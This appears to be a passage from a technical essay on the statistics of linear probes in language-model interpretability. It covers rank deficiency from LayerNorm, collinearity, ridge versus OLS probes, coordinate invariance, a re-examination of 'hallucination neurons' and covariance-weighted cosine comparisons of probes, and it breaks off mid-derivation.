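The coefficient of dimension 3 is negative, positive or zero depending on the software and the column order, so attributing a prediction to that dimension is arbitrary. Some combinations of coefficients are still unique, such as slope 1 minus slope 2, which is 3 in all four solutions. In general, $c^\top\hat\beta$ is unique exactly when $c^\top v = 0$ for every $v$ with $Xv = 0$. The prediction for a new text is therefore unique only if the text's embedding obeys the same dependence. For the embedding (1, 1, 1), whose entries don't sum to zero, the four solutions predict −5, 4, 1 and 0.

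### Fewer examples than dimensions

A matrix with $n$ rows has rank at most $n$, so a researcher who fits 4,096 dimensions and an intercept to 1,000 texts leaves at least 3,097 directions in coefficient space undetermined. The fit usually reproduces every training target exactly, even if the targets are random numbers. The residuals are then all zero and can't be used to estimate the error variance.

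Repeated embeddings don't raise the rank. In a left-to-right language model, a token's embedding depends only on that token and the ones before it. If 1,000 prompts open with the same ten words, the rows for those words are 1,000 copies of the same few embeddings.

The same limit applies to estimates of how many dimensions a network uses. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) recorded activations on 200 prompts and counted the singular values of their covariance matrix above 0.01. It found 57 to 63 in a Llama model with 4,096 dimensions and 116 to 139 in a Qwen model with 2,048, and concluded that the vast majority of the activation space is "semantically inert". But if each prompt supplies one vector, the 200 vectors can vary in at most 199 directions, so at least 3,897 directions in the Llama model would show no variance in this sample even if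 the model used them.

### Probes that read LayerNorm output

Collecting more text cures a shortage of examples, but it doesn't help if the network's architecture creates the dependence. LayerNorm, a normalisation step in many language models, does this. It takes a vector $h$ with $d$ entries, subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies each entry by a learned gain $g_k$ and adds a learned bias $b_k$. A small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero:

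$$z_k = g_k \frac{h_k - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + b_k$$

If no gain is zero, we can subtract the bias, divide by the gain and sum over the entries:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{z_k - b_k}{g_k} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} \sum_{k=1}^{d} (h_k - \mu) = 0$$

The last sum is zero because deviations from a mean sum to zero. Moving the biases to the other side gives $\sum_k z_k/g_k = \sum_k b_k/g_k$. The right-hand side is the same for every token, so this weighted sum of the embedding columns is a multiple of the intercept column. The design matrix therefore has $d+1$ columns but rank at most $d$, however many tokens it includes.

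For example, if $h = (1, 2, 6)$, the gains are (1, 2, 0.5) and the biases are (0, 1, 0), then $h$ has mean 3 and standard deviation 2.16, and the output $z$ is about (−0.926, 0.074, 0.694). This output satisfies the identity $z_1 + 0.5z_2 + 2z_3 = 0.5$, as would the output for any other $h$. Adding (1, 0.5, 2) to a probe's slopes and subtracting 0.5 from its intercept therefore changes no prediction. The slope for the dimension with the smallest gain shifts the most, so that coefficient is the least certain.

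Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023), in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*, prove the identity for LayerNorm without the gain and bias, where subtracting the mean makes every output orthogonal to the vector of all ones. Riechers (2024), in *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm*, adds the gain and bias and shows that the output minus the bias is orthogonal to the vector with entries $1/g_k$. Riechers also covers dimensions with zero gain. Such a dimension always equals its bias, so it duplicates the intercept and lowers the rank by one. The identity then no longer holds for the remaining dimensions, because their deviations from the mean need not sum to zero when the zero-gain dimension's deviation is left out.

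Whether a probe has this problem depends on which activations it uses. Most recent models that use LayerNorm apply it to the input of each attention and feed-forward block but leave the residual stream, the running total to which each block adds its output, unnormalised. The identity therefore does not apply to a probe on the residual stream. BERT, an older model, applies LayerNorm at the end of every layer, so the identity holds for all its hidden states. It also holds for the last hidden state that the Hugging Face library returns for GPT-2, which has been through a LayerNorm.

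If a weighted sum of the embedding dimensions equals the same constant for every token vector, it also equals that constant for the average of a text's token vectors. Rescaling each vector to length 1, as many embedding models do, generally breaks this identity, because the weighted sum becomes the constant divided by the vector's original length, which varies between texts. If the length varies little, a near dependence remains.

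A researcher can restore full rank by dropping one dimension with non-zero gain, but every remaining coefficient then depends on which one is dropped. The gain-weighted difference between two slopes, $g_j\hat\beta_j - g_k\hat\beta_k$, is the same in every solution, because the identity lets each slope shift by $c/g_k$ with the same $c$, which cancels in the difference.

### RMSNorm and the all-ones direction

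The Llama models use RMSNorm, which skips the mean subtraction. It divides each entry by the root mean square of all the entries and multiplies by the gain. The output satisfies $\sum_k (z_k/g_k)^2 \approx d$, so the outputs lie close to the surface of an ellipsoid. OLS still has a unique solution as long as the points don't all lie in a flat subspace. Points on a circle, for example, don't all lie on a line, so a regression on their two coordinates has a unique solution.

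Hidden states in RMSNorm models are nearly orthogonal to the all-ones vector. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) reports the angle between the states and this vector for seven models, measured over a million tokens of Wikipedia text. The average was 90.01 degrees for Llama-3-8B and 89.47 degrees for Llama-2-7B, both of which use RMSNorm, with a standard deviation of 0.15 degrees for each. The other five models use LayerNorm. In four of them, the angle was also close to 90 degrees before normalisation, while in GPT-2 XL it averaged 101.48 degrees.

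In 4,096 dimensions, almost any two directions are nearly orthogonal, so an average angle of 90 degrees is unremarkable. The spread of 0.15 degrees is more informative, because the angle between a random vector and a fixed direction would have a standard deviation of about 0.9 degrees. The smaller spread means that the all-ones direction holds about one thirty-fifth as much squared length as an average direction would. Because this share is not zero, a probe's coefficients remain defined, but their component along the all-ones direction may be poorly determined.

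After LayerNorm, the measured angles aren't exactly 90 degrees either. In GPT-J, they averaged 89.59 degrees with a spread of 1.69. This doesn't contradict the identity, because the identity is about the vector of $1/g_k$ and holds only after subtracting the bias.

### Variance inflation and the condition number

Near dependence, or collinearity, violates none of the OLS conditions. The coefficients exist, they are unbiased if the other conditions hold, and the usual standard errors account for the problem by growing. Let $r_j^2$ be the share of the variance of dimension $j$ that the other dimensions linearly predict, and $s_j^2$ its variance. Then

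$$\mathrm{var}(\hat\beta_j) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n s_j^2} \times \frac{1}{1 - r_j^2}$$

The second factor, the variance inflation factor (VIF), is the ratio of the estimate's variance to what it would be if dimension $j$ were uncorrelated with the others. With two dimensions and a correlation of 0.8, the VIF is $1/(1 - 0.64) = 2.8$, so the standard error is 1.7 times as large. If the other dimensions predict 99% of a dimension's variance, the VIF is 100 and the standard error is ten times as large. Under the LayerNorm identity, each dimension is an exact function of the others, so every VIF is infinite even though only one direction is undetermined.

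With thousands of dimensions, the sample VIF rises even if the dimensions are uncorrelated in the population. In the birth-year probe, with 8,000 prompts, the other 4,095 dimensions would explain about half the sample variance of an independent dimension, which gives a VIF of about 2.

The condition number summarises near dependence across the whole embedding. For centred data, it is the largest standard deviation of any principal component divided by the smallest. In the Llama-2-7B activations of the birth-year study, the top component has a variance of 25,570, and the variance along the OLS probe's direction is 0.021. The smallest component's variance can be no larger than 0.021, so the condition number is at least $\sqrt{25{,}570/0.021}$, or about 1,100. Statisticians often treat values of 30 or more as a warning, usually after giving all columns the same scale.

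Some coefficients can be reliable even when the condition number is high. The coefficient on a principal component has standard error $\sigma/(\sqrt{n}\,s)$, where $s$ is that component's standard deviation. Multiplying the top component by 100 therefore raises the condition number without changing the other components' standard errors.

### How concentrated embeddings are

Researchers have mostly measured how few components hold most of the variance. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, recorded activations for words in English sentences and counted the principal components needed to reach 90% of their variance:

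| Model | Dimensions | First layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,722 | 2,051 | 1,119 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 1,772 | 2,279 | 1,550 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 1,129 | 794 | 611 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 1,952 | 1 | 1,925 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 835 | 1 | 452 |

In the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the top half of the principal components accounts for 90% of the variance. An average component in the bottom half has a ninth of the variance of an average one in the top half, so its coefficient has roughly three times the standard error. In Pythia and Qwen2.5, a single component accounts for at least 90% of the variance. Li and Subramani found that this concentration coincides with extremely large activations in a few dimensions. Activations reach about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

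Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, used two measures that avoid choosing a threshold such as 90%. If the component variances are $\lambda_i$ and their shares of the total are $\tilde\lambda_i$, the measures are

$$\text{participation ratio} = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \tilde\lambda_i \log \tilde\lambda_i\Big)$$

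The participation ratio and the effective rank both equal the number of components if all variances are equal, and 1 if a single component has all the variance. Variances of 9 and 1 give a participation ratio of 1.2 and an effective rank of 1.4. Chakraborty and colleagues divide both measures by the number of components to compare models of different sizes. In the middle layers of all eight models they tested, both measures fell to their minimum, so nearly all the variance lay in one direction.

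One of the eight was Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the Llama model in which Li and Subramani found no collapse. The results probably differ because the studies used different tokens. Extreme activations in Llama models tend to occur at the first token of the input. Chakraborty and colleagues pooled all tokens, while Li and Subramani recorded only words, and so excluded the special start token that comes first in Llama. If this explanation is right, leaving out the first token of each text can change a probe's measured collinearity as much as changing the model.

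The number of components that hold most of the variance also differs greatly between model families. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) counts the components needed to hold 98% of the variance at the layer where each model's representations of different languages overlap most. The count was 2 for Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B, 1,702 for XGLM-4.5B and 3,477 for OPT-6.7B.

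Components that account for little of the variance in embeddings can still predict a target well, so discarding them may discard the signal. Holmström and colleagues found, for example, that information about which language a text is in lies largely outside the top components. A probe on Qwen3-8B may therefore need more than two components.

Embedding models, which produce one vector per text, are also redundant in that many dimensions can be removed with little loss of performance. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) found that keeping only the first 25% of the dimensions reduced performance very slightly. For classification and clustering, fewer than 0.5% of the dimensions performed nearly as well as all of them. When many small subsets of dimensions predict equally well, good performance is weak evidence that one dimension matters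 more than another.

### The weight on a principal component

Emneby and colleagues work out what low-variance components do to a probe. Let $z_i$ be an example's value on component $i$, with the mean subtracted, and $w_i$ the probe's weight on it. Because the components are uncorrelated in the sample, the sum of squared errors separates into one problem per component. Minimising $\sum (w_i z_i - y)^2$ over the examples, with a centred target $y$, gives

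$$w_i = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(z_i, y)}{\mathrm{var}(z_i)}$$

Now suppose the component has no relation to the target in the population. Its covariance in a sample of $n$ examples still won't be exactly zero. It will typically be about $\sigma_i\sigma_y/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_y$ are the standard deviations of the component and the target. Dividing by the variance $\sigma_i^2$ gives the typical size of the weight:

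$$|w_i| \approx \frac{\sigma_y}{\sigma_i\sqrt{n}}$$

The weight on an unrelated component grows without limit as the component's standard deviation shrinks. The component's contribution to the prediction is the weight times the component's value, and its typical size is $\sigma_y/\sqrt{n}$ whatever the standard deviation. Low-variance components can therefore dominate the coefficient vector while influencing the predictions no more than other noise does.

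Ridge regression adds $\lambda\sum_i w_i^2$ to the quantity being minimised, which changes only the denominator:

$$w_i = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(z_i, y)}{\mathrm{var}(z_i) + \lambda/n}$$

With 8,000 examples, a target of variance 1 and $\lambda = 10^4$, the added term is 1.25. The typical weights on an unrelated component are then:

| Component variance | OLS weight | Ridge weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |
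| 1 | 0.011 | 0.0050 |
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.00089 |
| 0.0001 | 1.1 | 0.00009 |

The penalty barely changes the weight on high-variance components and nearly removes the weight on those with variance far below 1.25. Ridge also has a unique solution when the design matrix lacks full rank, since a component with zero variance gets zero weight. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, that solution approaches the minimum-norm one. As $\lambda$ grows, the direction of the weights approaches the direction of the embeddings' covariance with the target, so a high-variance component unrelated to the target still gets little weight. The penalty also biases the weights, because it applies the same shrinkage factors to components that are related to the target.

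### Experiments on a toy model and Llama-2-7B

Emneby and colleagues tested whether this matters for interpretation by comparing OLS and ridge probes with a direction found by intervention, using distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS copies an activation's value along a candidate direction from one input to another and adjusts the direction by gradient descent until the output changes as intended.

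The birth-year experiment copied this value from the activation for one person's name into the activation for another's. If the model uses the direction for birth year, its predicted decade should move towards the first person's birth decade. The intervention loss is the mean squared difference between the predicted decade and the first person's birth decade, with the difference measured in decades before squaring.

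The second experiment used a small transformer, with four layers and a width of 64, that other researchers had trained on sequences from a hidden Markov model. The Markov model moves at random among three hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step. The best prediction of the next symbol depends on the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. The probe's targets were these three probabilities, which Emneby and colleagues could calculate exactly. They also enumerated every sequence of one to eight symbols and weighted each by its probability, so the data were the whole population, with no sampling error. To test a probe, they shifted the activation until the probe's output matched a chosen set of probabilities, then compared the network's next-symbol prediction with the correct one.

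| Experiment | Method | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov | OLS | 0.000095 | 0.214 | $1.16 \times 10^{-8}$ | 89.8° |
| | Ridge, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.0040 | 0.00195 | 5.10 | 28.9° |
| | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.00188 | 9.72 | 0° |
| Birth year | OLS | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| | Ridge, $\lambda = 10^4$ | 0.251 | 7.07 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
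| | DAS | 0.689 | 6.42 | 8.28 | 0° |

In the toy model, as with the birth-year probe, OLS predicted best, but intervening along its direction had almost no effect. Without intervention, the model's birth-year loss is 13.7, which corresponds to a typical miss of 3.7 decades. Ridge reduced the typical miss to 2.7 decades and DAS to 2.5. The ridge probes also pointed much closer to the DAS directions than the OLS probes did, although Emneby and colleagues fitted them only to predict the target and used interventions only to choose $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ rose, the probe loss rose steadily, while the intervention loss fell and then rose.

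Testing on held-out data revealed the problem with the OLS probe in only one of the two experiments. When Emneby and colleagues fitted the birth-year probes to 80% of the prompts and tested them on the rest, the OLS loss rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the ridge loss rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. On held-out hidden Markov sequences, OLS still had a much lower loss than ridge (0.00043 against 0.0049), even though its direction had no effect.

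Sampling noise explains the birth-year result well, and a much larger sample would reduce that noise. It can't explain the toy-model result, because the data there were complete and the OLS coefficients were those of the best linear predictor, apart from numerical error. Those coefficients give large weights to low-variance components whose small covariance with the target is real. More data would therefore make the coefficients more precise without making them a better guide to what the network uses. Emneby and colleagues leave open where the covariance comes from.

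Half the prompts were used to find the components, and the other half to measure each component's covariance with birth year. Of the 4,096 components, 120 had a covariance more than three standard errors from zero. Noise alone would produce about 11, which suggests that roughly a hundred components have a detectable relation to birth year.

Some of the other 3,976 components may still be related to the target. With 4,000 prompts, three standard errors correspond to a correlation of 0.047. If each of these components had a true correlation of 0.01 with the target, few of their estimated correlations would exceed that threshold, but together the components would explain 40% of the target's variance.

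The evidence that the heavily weighted components are inactive is also incomplete for Llama. Swapping them one at a time barely changed the output, but several might still change it together. Emneby and colleagues therefore ran DAS within the 100 components with the largest OLS weights and found no direction that changed the output. However, those 100 hold only 34.8% of the probe's squared weight, and the search left out the thousands of components that hold the rest.

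### A component with almost no variance

In the toy model, a single component with a variance of about $10^{-18}$ holds 0.915 of the OLS probe's squared weight. Ranking components by the size of their coefficients would put it first, but it contributes almost nothing to the predictions. The variance along the probe's direction is the average of the component variances, weighted by their shares of squared weight. This component adds about $0.9 \times 10^{-18}$ to a total of $1.16 \times 10^{-8}$, which is less than one ten-billionth of the total.

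The component may be the LayerNorm identity, with rounding error in place of an exact zero. This is an inference that Emneby and colleagues don't make. They recorded the activations "at the final LayerNorm", and if that means its output, the direction with entries $1/g_k$ should have exactly zero variance without rounding. If the activations come from just before the LayerNorm, the explanation fails. In single precision, a common number format for neural networks, the rounding error is around $10^{-9}$ for numbers near 0.05 and $10^{-8}$ for numbers near 1, which gives variances of roughly $10^{-18}$ to $10^{-16}$. The observed value is at the low end of this range. Double precision would give a far smaller variance, around $10^{-32}$. Comparing the component with the vector of $1/g_k$ would show whether the explanation is right.

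If the inference is correct, OLS had no unique solution in the toy model, and the weight on this component depended on rounding and on the software. The main result would probably still hold. Without the component, the probe's direction would have a variance of about $1.4 \times 10^{-7}$, still tens of millions of times smaller than the ridge probe's. Emneby and colleagues also ran DAS within the seven components that hold over 99.9% of the squared weight, and again found no direction that changed the output.

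### Limits of the case for ridge

Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the ridge penalty by its intervention loss, but their theory supports only the claim that OLS tends to put large weights on low-variance components that may have nothing to do with how the network works. It doesn't show that ridge finds the directions the network uses, or that those directions have high variance. In Llama-2-7B, the best ridge direction had a variance of 3.83 and put little weight on the top component, whose variance was about 6,700 times larger, so choosing the direction with the most variance would have failed.

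The evidence for ridge comes from two experiments, only one of which used a large language model. In that experiment, the best ridge probe still left about half of the original intervention loss. The theory also covers only continuous targets, while most probes in practice are logistic classifiers.

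## Which coordinates the coefficients refer to

A probe's coefficients belong to particular embedding dimensions, but a researcher can write the same embeddings in other coordinates, for example by rescaling each dimension or switching to principal components. Suppose we replace every embedding $h$ with $Ah$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix. No information is lost, because multiplying by $A^{-1}$ recovers the old embedding. The probe's prediction becomes

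$$\beta_0 + \beta^\top h = \beta_0 + \beta^\top A^{-1}(Ah) = \beta_0 + (A^{-\top}\beta)^\top (Ah)$$

The slopes $A^{-\top}\beta$, the inverse transpose of $A$ times the old slopes, therefore give the same predictions on the new embeddings as $\beta$ gave on the old ones. Since this holds for every $\beta$, the same set of predictions is possible with both versions of the embeddings, so the least-squares predictions are also the same. Ding states this as an invariance property of OLS.

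Suppose the slopes are (2, 0), so dimension 2 has no weight, and we rotate the embeddings by 45 degrees:

$$A = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{-\top}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.41 \\ 1.41 \end{pmatrix}$$

For a text with embedding (1.5, 0.5), the attributions change as follows:

| | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
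| Slope before rotation | 2 | 0 | |
| Value before rotation | 1.5 | 0.5 | |
| Slope × value | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Slope after rotation | 1.41 | 1.41 | |
| Value after rotation | 0.71 | 1.41 | |
| Slope × value | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The prediction is the same, but the share attributed to dimension 2 rises from zero to two thirds. Both attributions are correct for their own coordinates, because the new dimension 2 is a mixture of the two old ones. Rescaling is less of a problem, because multiplying a dimension by 10 divides its slope by 10, so the product of slope and value stays the same.

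The rule requires full rank. Harris (2019), in *Characterizing the invariances of learning algorithms using category theory*, gives a counterexample with one training example, whose embedding is (1, 0) and whose target is 1. Slopes of $(1, a)$ fit it perfectly for any $a$. The map that sends $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(x_1 + x_2, x_2)$ leaves the training data unchanged, so the software returns the same slopes, but under the rule they should become $(1, a-1)$. No method of choosing among tied solutions, including the minimum-norm one, can satisfy the rule for every $A$.

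### What a change of coordinates leaves unchanged

Suppose the two slope estimates in the example are uncorrelated and each has a standard error of 0.5. Their t-statistics are 4 and 0 before the rotation, and 2.83 and 2.83 after it. A researcher who tests each dimension separately finds one significant dimension before the rotation and two after it. The joint F-test evaluates the hypothesis that all slopes are zero. With uncorrelated estimates, its statistic is the average of the squared t-statistics, which is 8 both before and after the rotation.

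A test of a single direction also gives the same result if we transform the direction along with the embedding. When the embedding moves by $c$, the prediction changes by $c^\top\beta$. In the new coordinates the same move is $Ac$, and $(Ac)^\top A^{-\top}\beta = c^\top\beta$. For example, if $c$ is the difference between the average embeddings of formal and informal texts, the estimated effect of that difference and its t-statistic are the same in both coordinate systems.

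| Quantity | Any invertible $A$ | Rotation only |
|---|---|---|
| OLS fitted values, residuals and R² | same | same |
| Joint F-test of all slopes | same | same |
| Test of a direction $c$ that becomes $Ac$ | same | same |
| Ridge predictions | change | same |
| Cosine between two probes' weight vectors | changes | same |
| Lasso predictions | change | change |
| Ranking of dimensions by coefficient | changes | changes |
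| t-tests of single dimensions | change | change |

### Penalties depend on the coordinates

The ridge penalty is proportional to the squared length of the weight vector. Rotations preserve lengths, so they don't change ridge's predictions, but rescaling does. Harris shows the effect of rescaling with one example, $x = b$ and $y = 1$, for which the ridge coefficient is $b/(b^2+\lambda)$. If $b$ and $\lambda$ are both 1, the prediction is 0.5. Recording $x$ in units a tenth of the size makes $b = 10$, and the prediction rises to 0.99, because the coefficient is so small that the penalty hardly matters.

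According to Ding, the usual remedy is to standardise every dimension first. Units then no longer affect the result, but rotations do, because the rotated dimensions have different standard deviations. Giving every principal component a variance of 1 would make ridge unaffected by any invertible map, but the penalty would then shrink every component by the same factor, and the probe would point in the same direction as OLS. The advantage that Emneby and colleagues found for ridge in the birth-year probe therefore depends on the scale at which Llama-2 happens to store each component.

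The lasso penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values (an L1 penalty) and sets many coefficients to exactly zero. In the example above, this sum is 2 before the rotation and 2.83 after it, so the penalty favours the original axes. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) notes that reordering the dimensions leaves an L1 penalty unchanged, but some rotations change it.

*Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues, 2024) calls an algorithm rotation invariant if its predictions stay the same when the training and test examples are rotated together. OLS and ridge regression are both rotation invariant. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) proves that logistic regression is too, when it is trained from zero weights by gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps).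 These methods cannot favour a solution just because it lies along a coordinate axis.

That is a disadvantage when the target does depend on a single dimension. Warmuth and colleagues study a target equal to one of $d$ features plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, with a training set that repeats $d$ orthogonal examples $m$ times. On a scale where predicting zero for every example has an error of 1, they prove that any rotation-invariant algorithm has an expected error of at least

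$$\frac{d-1}{d}\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+m}$$

With 4,096 features, 8,192 examples and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the bound is about one third. Simple algorithms that favour sparse solutions have provably much smaller errors, so a sparse probe is a good choice if the axes are meaningful. If the quantity lies along an arbitrary direction, it depends on many dimensions, and sparsity does not reduce the error in this way.

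### When an axis has a meaning of its own

The case for treating axes as arbitrary is strongest for the residual stream. Each block reads the stream through one weight matrix and writes to it through another, so we can rotate the stream and adjust the matrices without changing the network's outputs. Any rotation works with RMSNorm, because its gains can be folded into the next matrix, while LayerNorm permits rotations that keep the all-ones direction fixed. We have similarly little reason to treat the axes of sentence embeddings as meaningful, since users mostly compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which rotation doesn't affect.

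A neuron, by contrast, is one entry of the hidden layer inside a feed-forward block, where the network applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately. ReLU, for example, replaces negative entries with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU doesn't change, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Rotating the hidden layer therefore changes what the network computes, so the architecture fixes the neuron axes.

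Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examine evidence that trained residual streams depart somewhat from the theory because their individual coordinates are special. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, a common training algorithm that scales each parameter's update separately. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the cause is neither LayerNorm nor limited numerical precision. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* explains the mechanism with a thought experiment in which we rotate a network's parameters, train it and rotate back. With plain stochastic gradient descent, the result is the same network as training without the rotation, but with Adam it is a different one.

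*From Attention to Activation* adds experimental support. It modifies the softmax function in attention and introduces a version of Adam that transforms the gradients with orthogonal matrices. Together, the changes reduced the kurtosis of the hidden states from 1,657 to 3.1. Kurtosis measures how extreme the largest values are, and a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

However, a coordinate can be unusual, for example by having enormous activations, without representing anything a person would recognise, such as birth year or truth. The axes also don't correspond between networks. McCann (2026) found in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that the residual streams of independently trained transformers differ by an essentially random rotation.

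Sparse autoencoders offer another set of axes. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to reconstruct each activation from a large dictionary of features, with only a few active at once. Rotating the features would generally make more of them active, so training for sparsity fixes the axes. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) argues for using such features instead of neurons, based on a million-feature autoencoder trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. 82% of the features had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. Randomly chosen features were also easier to interpret, on average, than randomly chosen neurons.

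*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) objects that recent work on circuits, the parts of a network that jointly perform a task, has not used neurons as a baseline, so the size of the gain from learned features is unknown. It recommends exhausting the neuron basis before turning to learned features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studies transcoders, which replace a feed-forward layer with a wider, sparser one, and concludes that many of their features are "neurons in disguise". Retraining a dictionary of learned features from a different random seed can change the features, and this instability is concentrated among those that don't match a neuron.

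The two findings about matching neurons are compatible because transcoders imitate a single feed-forward layer, whereas the Claude features came from the residual stream, which sums the output of many layers. Unlike the features, neurons don't depend on how someone trained a dictionary, so they have the advantage of being the same for everyone who studies a given network.

A probe's coefficients may not be meaningful even when each axis corresponds to a meaningful feature. With a million features, OLS needs more than a million examples to have a unique solution, and even then the way it divides weight among correlated features can be unstable.

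### The hallucination neurons

In 2025 Gao and colleagues reported that a very small set of neurons, which they called H-neurons, predicts when a language model will hallucinate, or give an answer unsupported by facts. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) re-examined this claim on two versions of Google's Gemma 3 4B, one adapted to medicine. The model has 34 layers of 10,240 neurons each, 348,160 in total.

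H-neurons are the neurons with non-zero coefficients in a logistic regression, fitted with an L1 penalty, that predicts whether a model's answers are wrong. The regression's inputs are each neuron's share of what its layer adds to the residual stream. The data came from 2,000 questions in each of three datasets, with ten answers sampled per question. Only questions whose ten answers were all right or all wrong were kept.

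When there are far more features than examples, the penalty determines which neurons the probe selects. Suppose two neurons are identical and their weights must sum to 2. The L1 penalty is 2 whether the probe puts all the weight on one neuron or splits it, so it favors neither. A squared (L2) penalty is 4 for a single neuron and 2 for an even split, so it spreads the weight. If the neurons are merely very similar, chance variation in the sample can determine which one an L1 probe keeps.

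Cavus and colleagues ran three checks on the standard Gemma model. First, they counted the selected neurons whose correlation with some unselected neuron exceeded 0.7 in absolute value. Second, they refitted the probe to five random resamples of the data and measured the overlap between the selected sets as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. Third, they fitted a probe with an L2 penalty and checked how many of the selected neurons were among its largest coefficients.

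| Dataset | Neurons selected | With a correlation above 0.7 | Overlap between resamples | Also ranked highest under L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open (web searches) | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

Nineteen of the 22 selected neurons had a close substitute. This count would be more informative if compared with the same count for randomly chosen neurons, since most neurons may have a close match among 348,160. An overlap of 0.47 between two sets of ten means that they share about six neurons. We would expect L1 and L2 to disagree when neurons are correlated, and the disagreement doesn't show that either ranking is right.

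The probes predicted hallucination, with an AUROC of 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on BioASQ and 0.63 on NQ-Open. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated case scores above a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance. Cavus and colleagues say the first two results exceed the original ones, but they had removed the ambiguous questions, and the original figures are accuracies rather than AUROCs.

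The intervention results also held up, though the effects were small. Setting nine selected neurons to zero lowered Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%, and zeroing random neurons from the same layers did not reproduce the effect. In the medical model, accuracy on BioASQ fell from 48.6% to 47.7%. If the neurons simply caused hallucinations, switching them off should have raised accuracy. But the selection includes neurons with negative coefficients, which predict correct answers, so the direction of the effect is hard to interpret. Cavus and colleagues did not test whether the intervention harmed the model's general abilities. They proposed but did not run a comparison with neurons correlated with the selected ones, which would test more directly whether the selected neurons are special.

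The NQ-Open probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 on BioASQ, even though it shares no neurons with the BioASQ probe. This would make sense if many neurons carry overlapping information about hallucination and each fit selects a few of them. The selection isn't pure chance, since the TriviaQA and BioASQ probes share four neurons, including one in layer 16 that also appears in the medical model's BioASQ probe.

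### Comparing what two probes compute

Two probes can have very different coefficients and still give similar scores. The covariance-weighted cosine, also called the Mahalanobis cosine, measures their similarity using the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the embeddings:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations, so this cosine is the correlation between the scores. It doesn't depend on the coordinates, because changing them by $A$ turns $\Sigma$ into $A\Sigma A^\top$, which cancels the changes in the weights.

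Suppose two uncorrelated dimensions have variances of 100 and 0.01, and the two probes have weights (1, 5) and (1, −5). The ordinary cosine between the weights is −0.92, which suggests that the probes are nearly opposite. The covariance-weighted cosine is 0.995, because the dimension where their weights differ barely varies.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used this measure to explain when truthfulness probes transfer to new kinds of text. They trained logistic probes on Llama-3.3-70B for several kinds of truth, such as definitions, empirical facts and ethics, and for several kinds of lying. They tested each probe on every other dataset and compared it with the probe trained on that dataset. The covariance-weighted cosine between the two probes predicted the AUROC with an R² of 0.98, against 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. They attributed the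 difference to thousands of low-variance dimensions, which add noise to the ordinary cosine. The data had fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192.

The close fit is less surprising than it looks. The probe trained on the test dataset separates true from false almost perfectly there, so a correlation with its scores is nearly a correlation with the labels. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, derive the relation for two equally common classes with normally distributed scores. If $s$ is the gap between the class averages divided by the standard deviation within classes, and the classes are highly separable, then

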